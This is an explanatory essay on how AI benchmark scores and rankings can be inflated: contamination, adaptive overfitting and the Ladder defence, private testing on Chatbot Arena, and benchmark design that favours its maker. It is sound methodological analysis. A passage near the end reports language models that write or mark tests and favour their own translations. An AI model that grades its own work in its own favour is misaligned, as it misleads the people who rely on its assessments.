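Contamination often matters less than people fear. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) finds that even 12 copies of a question in a model's training data can stop significantly affecting its score if enough new training data follows, because the model forgets them. The makers of the Llemma models found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues found that the models scored almost as well on GSM1k.

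This is reassuring about a stray copy early in a long training run, but less so about copies near the end, when little new data follows. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data came late, during reinforcement learning.

Training on near copies of test questions can raise scores substantially. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and its accuracy on the *other* half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Its accuracy didn't rise on a set of detective puzzles, though it was close to guessing on those anyway. In a more realistic experiment, with four near copies of each question per 10,000 training examples, three models gained 10 to 11 points on questions whose copies they had not seen.

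Even that experiment probably exposed the model to more copied test questions than ordinary training would. The researchers took the rate from MBPP, whose exercises are common, and had found no natural copies of MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched. They also added copies of 125 questions at once, and these copies made up 5% of the training examples. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Near copies of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one kind lowered the score. Near copies of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than memorising a test.

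Comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar questions can exaggerate the effect too. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the programming problems most and least similar to their training data. But familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because common problems also tend to be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy CodeForces problems were more likely to have near copies.

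Contamination is a bigger problem for ranking models than for showing that they have improved. The worst drop on GSM1k was 8 points, and even that model solved more than a third of the new problems, so the progress in school arithmetic can't all be due to contamination. But 8 points is enough to change the order of leading models, such as the four whose launch scores on DeepSWE were within 8 points of one another. Their order might stay the same if the same questions had appeared equally often in their training data, but outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish that data.

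## Repeated testing on the same questions and reporting the best result

A score can overstate a model's ability even if the model wasn't trained on any of the questions, because its developers can use the scores to decide which changes to keep. Suppose the makers of the bookkeeping model try 100 small changes, run each new version on the same 200 questions and keep every change that raises the score. Some of these changes make the model better at bookkeeping, but others only happen to suit these 200 questions, and the developers can't tell them apart from the score. Researchers call the false part of the gain adaptive overfitting.

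### What feedback does to the margin of error

If the developers choose all their versions before they see any scores, the damage is small. For $k$ versions and $n$ independent questions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

of that version's long-run accuracy. This margin is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, so it grows very slowly as the developers add versions.

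The guarantee fails once they use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. The error can then reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* with an attack that anyone could carry out. For example, on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether a ledger entry is correct, an attacker who knows no bookkeeping submits 100 lists of random answers. The lists score 50% on average, but luck typically moves each one up or down by a point or two. Whenever a list scores below 50%, the attacker reverses all its answers, so that 48.7% becomes 51.3%. The lists now average about 51.3%. Finally, the attacker answers each question with the majority answer from the lists.

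On a typical question, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are right, give or take 5. That small edge is enough for the right answer to win the vote on about 60% of the questions. As long as $k$ is well below $n$, the final score is roughly

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

On new questions the same method would score 50%. Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them, so it wastes half the submissions and scores about 57%.

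The table compares the two situations on 1,000 questions.

| Submissions | Margin of error if all are fixed in advance | False gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 19 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 49 points |

Serious developers don't submit random answers, but a team that merges every change that slightly raises its score does something similar on a small scale, because it also accumulates many lucky gains on the same questions.

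### Showing only clear improvements

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, limits how often a team can submit. It also splits the test items into a public part, on which teams see their scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. The split protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard.

In Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser compares each submission with the same team's best score so far. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it still shows the old best. With a margin of 2 points, a team at 82% that submits a version scoring 83% still sees 82%, and can't tell whether the new version was slightly better or much worse.

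This works because the team learns little from its scores. A score can climb by 2 points at most 50 times, however many versions the team submits. Random submissions gain even less, because each success raises the score the next one must beat. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best score shown is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On 1,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises that bound by only about 12%. They also prove that no method can do better than $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ in the worst case, so a method with a better guarantee than the Ladder's may exist.

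They then re-scored 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it helps comes from their simulated attack, where the ordinary leaderboard became badly wrong and the Ladder's error stayed small.

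A team can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a team has ten accounts, the test must be about ten times as large to stay equally accurate. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related defence, in which people can query the test data only through a differentially private algorithm, meaning one whose answers barely depend on any single item.

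Both defences require an organiser who keeps the answers secret. They don't protect a benchmark like MMLU, because a developer can download the questions and answer key and privately score a thousand versions of a model.

### The best of 27

A developer doesn't have to combine results to inflate a score. Publishing the best one is enough. If $N$ versions have the same true accuracy $\mu$ and each score has a standard error $\sigma$, the best score is expected to be

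$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

If the errors in the scores follow a bell curve, the factor $c_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The correlation $\rho$ measures how closely the errors in different versions' scores move together. If $\rho$ is zero, the best of 27 bookkeeping models, each with a true accuracy of 82%, will score about 87% on the 200 questions, and the usual margin of error around that figure will be misleading.

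Different versions of a model usually have correlated chance errors in their scores, because they tend to get the same questions right. With a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from reporting the best score halves to under 3 points, which is still more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

Versions may also differ in quality, in which case picking the one with the highest score helps the developer find a better model. If the versions' true accuracies vary as much as the chance errors do, about half of the top scorer's lead over the average version is real. The developer could measure the real lead by testing that version on new questions, and could publish the new score instead.

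### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has ranked language models by public vote since 2023. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Nobody can memorise the test because visitors keep asking new questions, but a company can still enter many versions of a model and publish the best one's rating.

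Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied records of about 2 million votes on Arena and found that some companies had been testing repeatedly and reporting their best result. Arena let companies withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers saw no private models from academic laboratories.

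To see how much reporting only the best result could raise a score, they entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. One got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four models scored between them. Two variants of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, because their scores of 1,052 and 1,069 were only 17 points apart and each had a margin of about 20 points. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between the two scores will publish the higher one, even when the gap is due to chance.

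The size of the gain is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 should score 2.25 standard errors too high, so Arena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points. At that standard error, Meta's 27 variants would produce a gain of 10 points. With the wider margins in the identical-copy experiment, the gain would be about 22 points. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how many votes each variant receives before the company chooses.

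Arena also argued that the bias fades as people vote on the released model. This is an advantage over a static benchmark, where a developer can rerun the winner but can't get new questions, but the bias fades gradually. Arena promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias from the first 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points when Arena removed the label.

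The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and large companies entered more because they built more models. Singh and colleagues called the practice undisclosed and proposed publishing every score and limiting variants to, for example, three at a time. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began investigating after noticing that its own model was getting few votes. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including image models.

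Private testing gives a company data as well as scores, because the company sees what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions marked by a model. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is no substitute for human votes, but the experiment is still decent evidence that a developer can train a model to do better on Arena-style questions without improving it much elsewhere.

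In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may have been because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. If so, more votes would not have fixed the problem, because even a perfectly measured score would have described a different model. Singh and colleagues couldn't see how the private variants had scored, so we don't know how much selecting the best one contributed to Maverick's rank.

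### When researchers made ImageNet again

By the theory above, ImageNet scores should have been badly inflated by 2019, because researchers had spent most of a decade tuning their programs on its 50,000 public validation images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original, and paid workers on the same platform to label them under nearly the same instructions. They also built a new test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

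Every program did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order barely changed, and on ImageNet the new accuracy followed the old one closely:

$$\text{new} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2.$$

The slope is the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, so later programs tended to lose less accuracy. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points to 44.0%, while the best program fell by 10.7 points to 72.2%. Later programs had gone through more rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most if tuning had caused the drop.

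Recht and colleagues think that the new photographs were slightly harder. They drew three test sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. The sets differed in how readily the workers had matched each photograph to its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the hardest set and 2.1 points above it on the easiest, so a change in how the photographs were chosen, which few readers would notice, moved the scores by about 14 points. The study can't rule out that overfitting lowered every program's new score by the same amount, but that would not have affected the ranking.

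### More than 100 contests

Kaggle usually splits a contest's public and private items at random, so the private items should be no harder than the public ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. If teams had overfitted to the public items, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

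In the 34 contests that used accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 points, and about as often in one direction as in the other. Of the five exceptions, one had a faulty split and the others had very small test sets or data from very few people. The researchers found some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, but the effect was typically under 1 point.

The largest contest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public items. On yes/no questions, an attacker with that many submissions could have gained about 12 points. In the real contest, public and private scores agreed closely even among the top submissions.

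Blum and Hardt suggest that the worst case is so rare partly because a researcher who uses the test only to check whether a new program clearly beats the old best is following the Ladder without knowing it. Recht and colleagues add that programs built with similar methods make many of the same mistakes, so the best score among them owes less to luck.

These results are reassuring for large tests. Based on the contests scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting. Many of the tests in today's product launches are closer in size to Kaggle's exceptions than to its typical contests. GPQA-Diamond and DeepSWE, for example, have fewer than 200 items each. Kaggle's teams also couldn't see the answers, but language model developers often can.

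### A data set designed to be different

A new data set built the same way as ImageNet might preserve the ranking of models only because the two are so similar. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, therefore built a data set of the same size as ImageNet but different in almost every other way. Its 1,000 classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", are unrelated to ImageNet's, and each has 1,000 images. Software chose the images from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels.

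They took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent networks, and trained each from scratch on the new images. They fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget, to avoid favouring the familiar order. The best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine designs ranked in the same order on both data sets. Their relative progress also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on each.

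This is strong evidence that the progress on ImageNet was not limited to ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because the nine designs were landmarks from about a decade of research. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending the result to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring how capable a model is.

They conclude that a benchmark may not need clean labels to measure progress. That seems right for programs far from the maximum score, but less so for those near it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) re-checked the labels and found that progress on the original test corresponded closely to real progress among the weaker half of the programs, but less closely among the stronger half. Some programs agreed with the re-checked labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. At that level, a better program can lose points for correct answers where the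 original labels are wrong.

### Whether rankings hold for language models

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of several of these studies, argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He writes that scores change from one data set to the next, even when the data sets are similar, but rankings tend to stay the same. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers broke the statistical rules about reusing test data and still made progress.

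The argument relies on models having the same training data. In the ImageNet era everyone trained on the same images, and Salaudeen and Hardt also gave each design the same data. But developers of language models choose their own data, and Hardt accepts that training some models more than others for a test may distort rankings as well as scores.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks put an average of 24% of pairs in opposite orders, ignoring ties. Agreement was little higher between benchmarks of the same subject, with an average tau of 0.55 in mathematics.

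The researchers then trained every model on practice material for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, which means disagreement fell to about 12% of pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and in mathematics it rose to 0.84. Wang and Heckel saw the same pattern on two mathematics tests using their own method of preparing models, and rankings that already agreed continued to agree.

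Much of the old stability therefore returns when models get equal preparation, and Hardt's conclusion does apply to language models under that condition. Without equal preparation, two leading models of similar strength would probably swap places more often than 24% of the time, because the 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and many of those pairs should be easy to order.

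Developers may also find it hard to give up unequal preparation. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that, under current practice, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one developer can always gain by changing its training while the others keep theirs the same. If the organisers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

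Rankings that combine many tasks can also change at the top when weaker models are added, a problem that equal preparation alone may not remove. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and a leaderboard adds up their places, with the lowest total leading. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Then two weaker models join, finishing behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task, which raises its total to 6, so B leads with 5 even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and concludes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to these benchmarks. Comparing A and B directly on each task avoids the problem, but it gives no single winner if they are good at different things.

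## How a benchmark can be built so that its maker does well

Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping model and writes a test to compare it with a rival's. The company has to choose the tasks, scoring, harness and opponents, and most of these choices have several defensible options. The result can therefore favour the company's model even if nobody trains on the questions or reports only the best of many versions.

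### Where the tasks come from

A company writing a bookkeeping benchmark would naturally use material it already has, such as customers' ledgers, complaints to its support desk and problems its engineers have worked on. Its engineers have already improved its model on those problems, while a rival's engineers were working on others. The benchmark may still be a fair guide for the company's own customers, whose work it resembles, but it will be a poorer guide to how well the models do bookkeeping in general.

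The effect can be large. Suppose bookkeeping consists of 20 families of tasks, such as payroll, depreciation and tax returns. The two models are equally accurate overall, but the difference between them varies from family to family with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the company's model has an expected lead on its five best families of

$$4 \times \frac{1.87+1.41+1.13+0.92+0.75}{5} \approx 4.9 \text{ points},$$

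where the numbers on top are the expected values of the five largest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve.

| Families on the test | Expected lead of the company's model |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 |
| Its best 15 | 1.6 points |
| Its best 10 | 3.1 points |
| Its best 5 | 4.9 points |
| Five at random | 0, but typically off by about 1.6 points either way |

The rival could pick its own five best families and show a lead of the same size. The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this, because it covers the choice of items within the five families but not the choice of the families themselves.

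This can happen even if the company hasn't seen any scores. If it picks the five families its engineers know best, and their familiarity with a family has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's real lead on it, the expected lead is half as large, about 2.4 points.

If the company does look at scores before choosing the families, part of the lead may be luck. If each family has 100 items, and one model is right and the other wrong on 12% of them, chance alone makes the difference between their scores vary across families with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Most of the observed variation, which has a standard deviation of 4 points, would then be noise, and on new items from the same five families the lead would shrink from 4.9 points to about 1.2.

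*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Across those 70 choices, six of the more than 55 models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three. On a benchmark of 19 visual tasks, one model won on ordinary photographs, another on specialist images and a third on tests of scene structure. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner didn't come first on any single task, and leaving out one task could put either of two other models on top.

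Only six of the 55 models could win with any choice of four tasks. A maker can use task selection to get past a close rival, but it will rarely put a model that is far behind in first place.

Evaluators may also run only a subset of a benchmark's tasks to save money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested ways to choose a few tasks that rank agents in the same order as the full benchmark. For one method, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.99 on Terminal-Bench but only 0.48 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, so a subset chosen in good faith can also misrank agents.

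### Keeping the items that certain models fail

Makers often run existing models on their draft questions and discard those the models get right. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly, to reduce the risk that agents answer from memory. This filtering makes a test harder, especially for the models used as the filter.

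For example, models A and B might each solve 800 of 1,000 draft questions. They solve 700 in common, only A solves another 100, only B solves another 100, and neither solves the last 100. If the maker keeps only the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full set. In practice, A would score slightly above 0% on a second run, because a model's answers vary between runs. A company therefore gives its own model an advantage when it filters questions using only its rivals' models.

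Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested 18 models on four sets of language questions. For each model in turn, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the text and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

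Filtering also changed the rankings: all but the weakest models fell several places on the questions they had helped filter, and none rose. The original labellers disagreed more often about the questions that remained, so the models were compared on the most disputed answers. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering model's own score to judge how hard such a test is.

That advice applies to Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers also filtered their questions against leading models. Phan and colleagues present the low initial scores as evidence of a gap between models and experts, but the filter guaranteed low initial scores.

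A maker can also put its own models at a disadvantage. For SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* to check whether the questions were hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both. Working out how much the filter disadvantaged GPT-4o would also require both models' scores on the discarded questions.

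Filtering a benchmark against one model can also leave in shortcuts that other models can use. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Of 18 models that were not used in the filtering, four scored well above chance without seeing the question. A maker whose own model uses such clues could filter the benchmark against a weaker model and sincerely believe it had removed them.

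Selecting questions that particular models succeed on favours those models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, which could raise those families' safety scores. To check for this, its makers compared 15 models from these families with three from outside. This is the right comparison, but three outside models are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

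### What counts as a good score

The results on SimpleQA also show how much can depend on the metric. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of them. GPT-4o leads by 9.3 points on the share of all questions answered correctly, but Claude leads by 6.5 points on the share of attempted questions, with 44.5% against 38.0%. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that subtracts a penalty $p$ for each wrong answer:

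$$\text{score} = \text{share right} - p \times \text{share wrong}.$$

GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and Claude 36.1%, so Claude scores higher if the penalty $p$ for a wrong answer is above 0.38. A firm whose staff check every answer might reasonably choose a lower penalty, and a firm that acts on unchecked answers should choose a much higher one. OpenAI published all the figures, so readers can choose the penalty themselves, but a maker that published only one score could choose which model came out ahead.

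The maker has similar freedom in choosing weights. Suppose a test weights ten families equally. If the company splits payroll, one of the ten, into three families, payroll's share of the total rises from a tenth to a quarter. Duplicates can also be added by accident. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that adding outside re-measurements of thirteen benchmarks to a collection raises those benchmarks' share of the weight from 33.8% to 44.1% if every entry counts equally. A method that gives less weight to near-duplicates held the share to 35.9%.

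### The harness and the tuning

A company usually builds the harness around its own model, because it can test that model every day. If its agent finishes most tasks in 25 minutes, a 30-minute limit will seem generous, even if a rival needs 40. If its model writes short answers, its engineers might also never notice that the harness mishandles long ones. One harness in Liu and Han's tests apparently mishandled long answers from a Qwen model.

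Even well-known tests can be set up to favour a researcher's own model. Dehghani and colleagues found that researchers using the same Atari games disagreed about whether a training episode ends when the player loses a life or when the game is over. Some tuned their program's settings for each game, while others used the same settings for all of them. Dehghani and colleagues call fitting the test to the model "rigging the lottery", though they accept that researchers may do it without realising.

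A company can also bias a benchmark by tuning only its own model. If a week of work on the prompt would add 6 points to either of two equal bookkeeping models, and the company does that work only for its own, its model finishes 6 points ahead. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) recommends treating every competitor the same way. Testers can run all the models with default settings, which shows what an untrained user would get, or tune them all by the same procedure. They can also invite rival developers to tune their own entries, and name any who decline.

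### Tests that a model writes or marks

A company can save money by having a language model write the questions, mark the answers or both. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied whether such tests favour the model that makes them. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which makes one of the models they tested.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text then marked its translations. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best and tied models share the better rank.

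| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini each ranked first on their own test, and Claude ranked last on the other two. Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Claude's self-bias was 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55, compared with −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.26 for Gemini.

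To separate the effect of writing the test from that of marking it, the researchers kept the model-written texts but scored the translations with an independent program. The bias shrank to −0.24 for GPT-4.1, −0.12 for Gemini and −0.09 for Claude. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from writing the test for GPT-4.1, and from marking it for Claude. The models also favoured their own translations when they marked translations of texts that people had written.

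The writing bias probably arises because models rely on a few habits in languages they handle poorly. Gemini produced heavily repetitive text in 22.3% of cases, and a model tends to translate its own odd texts better than other models do. When the model also had to supply a reference translation, it seemed to avoid sentences it couldn't translate well. Choosing the 50 most varied of the 200 texts reduced the writing bias for all three models.

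The bias was much weaker where the models wrote well. When the original texts were in English, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 of a place in either direction. In a separate test with chat requests, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English or Korean, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 of a place higher than the other models ranked it. The bias is therefore probably a smaller problem for the many benchmarks written in English.

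The measure's weakness is that it treats the other two models' tests as the truth. If Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests each favour their own maker, they place Claude too low, and Claude's own bias looks larger than it is. The study is good evidence that the tests disagree in ways that favour their makers, but weaker evidence of how much each model's bias contributes.

Marking leaves less room for favouritism when the right answer is short and definite. OpenAI used a ChatGPT model to mark SimpleQA, and when Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its verdicts, they disagreed with only two.

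### Which rivals appear, and when

The company also chooses which models to compare with its own and how to run them. It might leave out the strongest competitor because access is expensive, use an older version of a rival's model because it already has the results, or run its own model at maximum effort and the others at their default settings. In a 2009 paper cited by Dehghani and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues blamed weak comparisons for a decade of stagnation in search engine research. Many reported improvements were over old methods that were no longer the best available.

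A company can also benefit from choosing when to publish. If it publishes in the week its model takes the lead, and publishes nothing after a rival's next release, its result can be true but soon out of date. It can also add tasks until its model is ahead. Suppose the two models are equally good and the company checks the score after each of ten equal batches of tasks. It will see a statistically significant lead for its own model at some point about 10% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it checked only once. If it also doesn't publish the comparisons it loses, it gains from the same selection that Singh and colleagues described for private model versions.

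### How far the choices reach together

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) measured the combined effect of such choices. It reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, based on 18 data sets. The reanalysis considered nine selections of data sets, two metrics, four ways to fill in results where a method had failed to run, and four ways to combine results across data sets. Together, these options gave 288 defensible versions of the same study.

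Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and another four came second. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, is a baseline that ignores everything known about the individual patient, and it came third in at least one version. Ten methods came last or tied for last in at least one version.

Few researchers would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also imitated someone who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven needed no more than two changes. The choice of metric and data sets affected the rankings most, and rankings varied more when there were fewer data sets.

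Nießl and colleagues warn against generalising from this example. Many of the methods performed almost equally well, so small changes could reorder them, and many of the differences would not have been statistically significant if tested. One method that used only ordinary clinical data still came first or second in about half of the versions. But leading AI models also tend to have similar scores, and companies often announce the order without a significance test.

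In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) promoted AINET, a method that they had invented for the purpose and expected to be no better than existing ones. It was a modified version of the elastic net, a standard method for predicting outcomes such as whether a patient falls ill. They published their plan in advance and tested AINET on simulated data, where it performed almost exactly like the ordinary elastic net.

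They then changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one had a curved effect, which let AINET beat some competitors under some conditions. AINET still barely improved on the elastic net, so they removed the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the conditions with few cases of illness per variable, where AINET looked best. A reader who saw only the final chart would have thought AINET was a real improvement.

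The researchers had a plausible excuse for each step. They could say that the remaining competitors already covered simple and flexible methods, that journals want short papers, and that AINET was designed for small samples with many variables. A reviewer might have asked for the elastic net, but couldn't have known that the researchers had changed the data after seeing the first results.

### Telling rigging from familiarity

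Pawel and colleagues misled on purpose to make a point, and they stress that researchers rarely act with malice. People tend to read ambiguous results in their own favour and are good at justifying this afterwards. An engineer who sees the company's model fail a payroll task may suspect that the task is faulty and check it, but accept the same failure from a rival's model without checking. After a few hundred such decisions, the test favours the company, even though every task the engineer deleted was faulty.

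Readers can't tell from the score whether a company rigged its benchmark deliberately. The company could publish the same lead whether it kept its five best families of test items because it knew them well or because it had seen the scores. If the lead shrinks on new items from those families, that suggests the company chose them after seeing results, but a lasting lead fits both explanations.

Records are more useful, especially ones that show when the company made each choice. If it fixed the families, metric and rivals in a dated plan before running any model, it can't have chosen them by their results. But a company could run the study privately first and register the plan afterwards, as Pawel and colleagues point out. Logs of every run are harder to fake and would also show whether staff retried failed runs for all the models or only for their own.

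The discarded families can also help show whether a benchmark was rigged. There are 15,504 ways to choose five families out of 20, so a company that chose without regard to its model's strengths would be very unlikely to pick exactly the five best. Familiarity makes that outcome much less surprising, so it isn't proof of rigging. A stated reason for dropping a family, such as unclear instructions, would be more suspicious if it applied equally to the families that stayed. Internal messages about which tasks "hurt" the company's model would be stronger evidence still.

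A company can also make some kinds of rigging difficult. Nießl and colleagues suggest hiding the names of the methods until the analysis is finished, so that nobody knows which method a choice favours. This would stop the engineer from checking only the company's own failures, but it wouldn't help if the tasks had come from the company's support desk. To address that problem, the company could publish the 15 families it left out, with both models' scores, so that anyone could work out that the lead over all 20 is zero.

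## How often makers win on their own benchmarks

A company can tilt a benchmark towards its own model in many ways. The best counts of how often makers win in practice come from bioinformatics and statistics. Researchers in these fields regularly invent new methods for analysing data, and they usually compare each one with older methods in the paper that introduces it.

### When authors test their own methods

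In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) surveyed 57 computational biology papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. None reported a method that was good but not the best. Norel and colleagues partly blame journals, some of which require authors to compare a new method with its competitors and so make them judges of their own work.

The choice of metric seems to matter a lot. Most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most of their methods failed to come first on every metric. Norel and colleagues think that many authors report results mainly from the niche where their method does well, sometimes without realising it.

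Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics conference at which every speaker showed a table ranking their own method first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. Self-interest could explain why the speakers ranked their own methods first, but not why they all ranked Bowtie above the other competitors.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) gives a more systematic count. It covers 5,100 articles published between 2010 and 2012 in seven journals of bioinformatics, statistics and machine learning. Of these, 55 used real data to compare at least two methods of sorting data into classes. Forty-three of the 55 introduced a new method, and the other 12 only compared existing ones.

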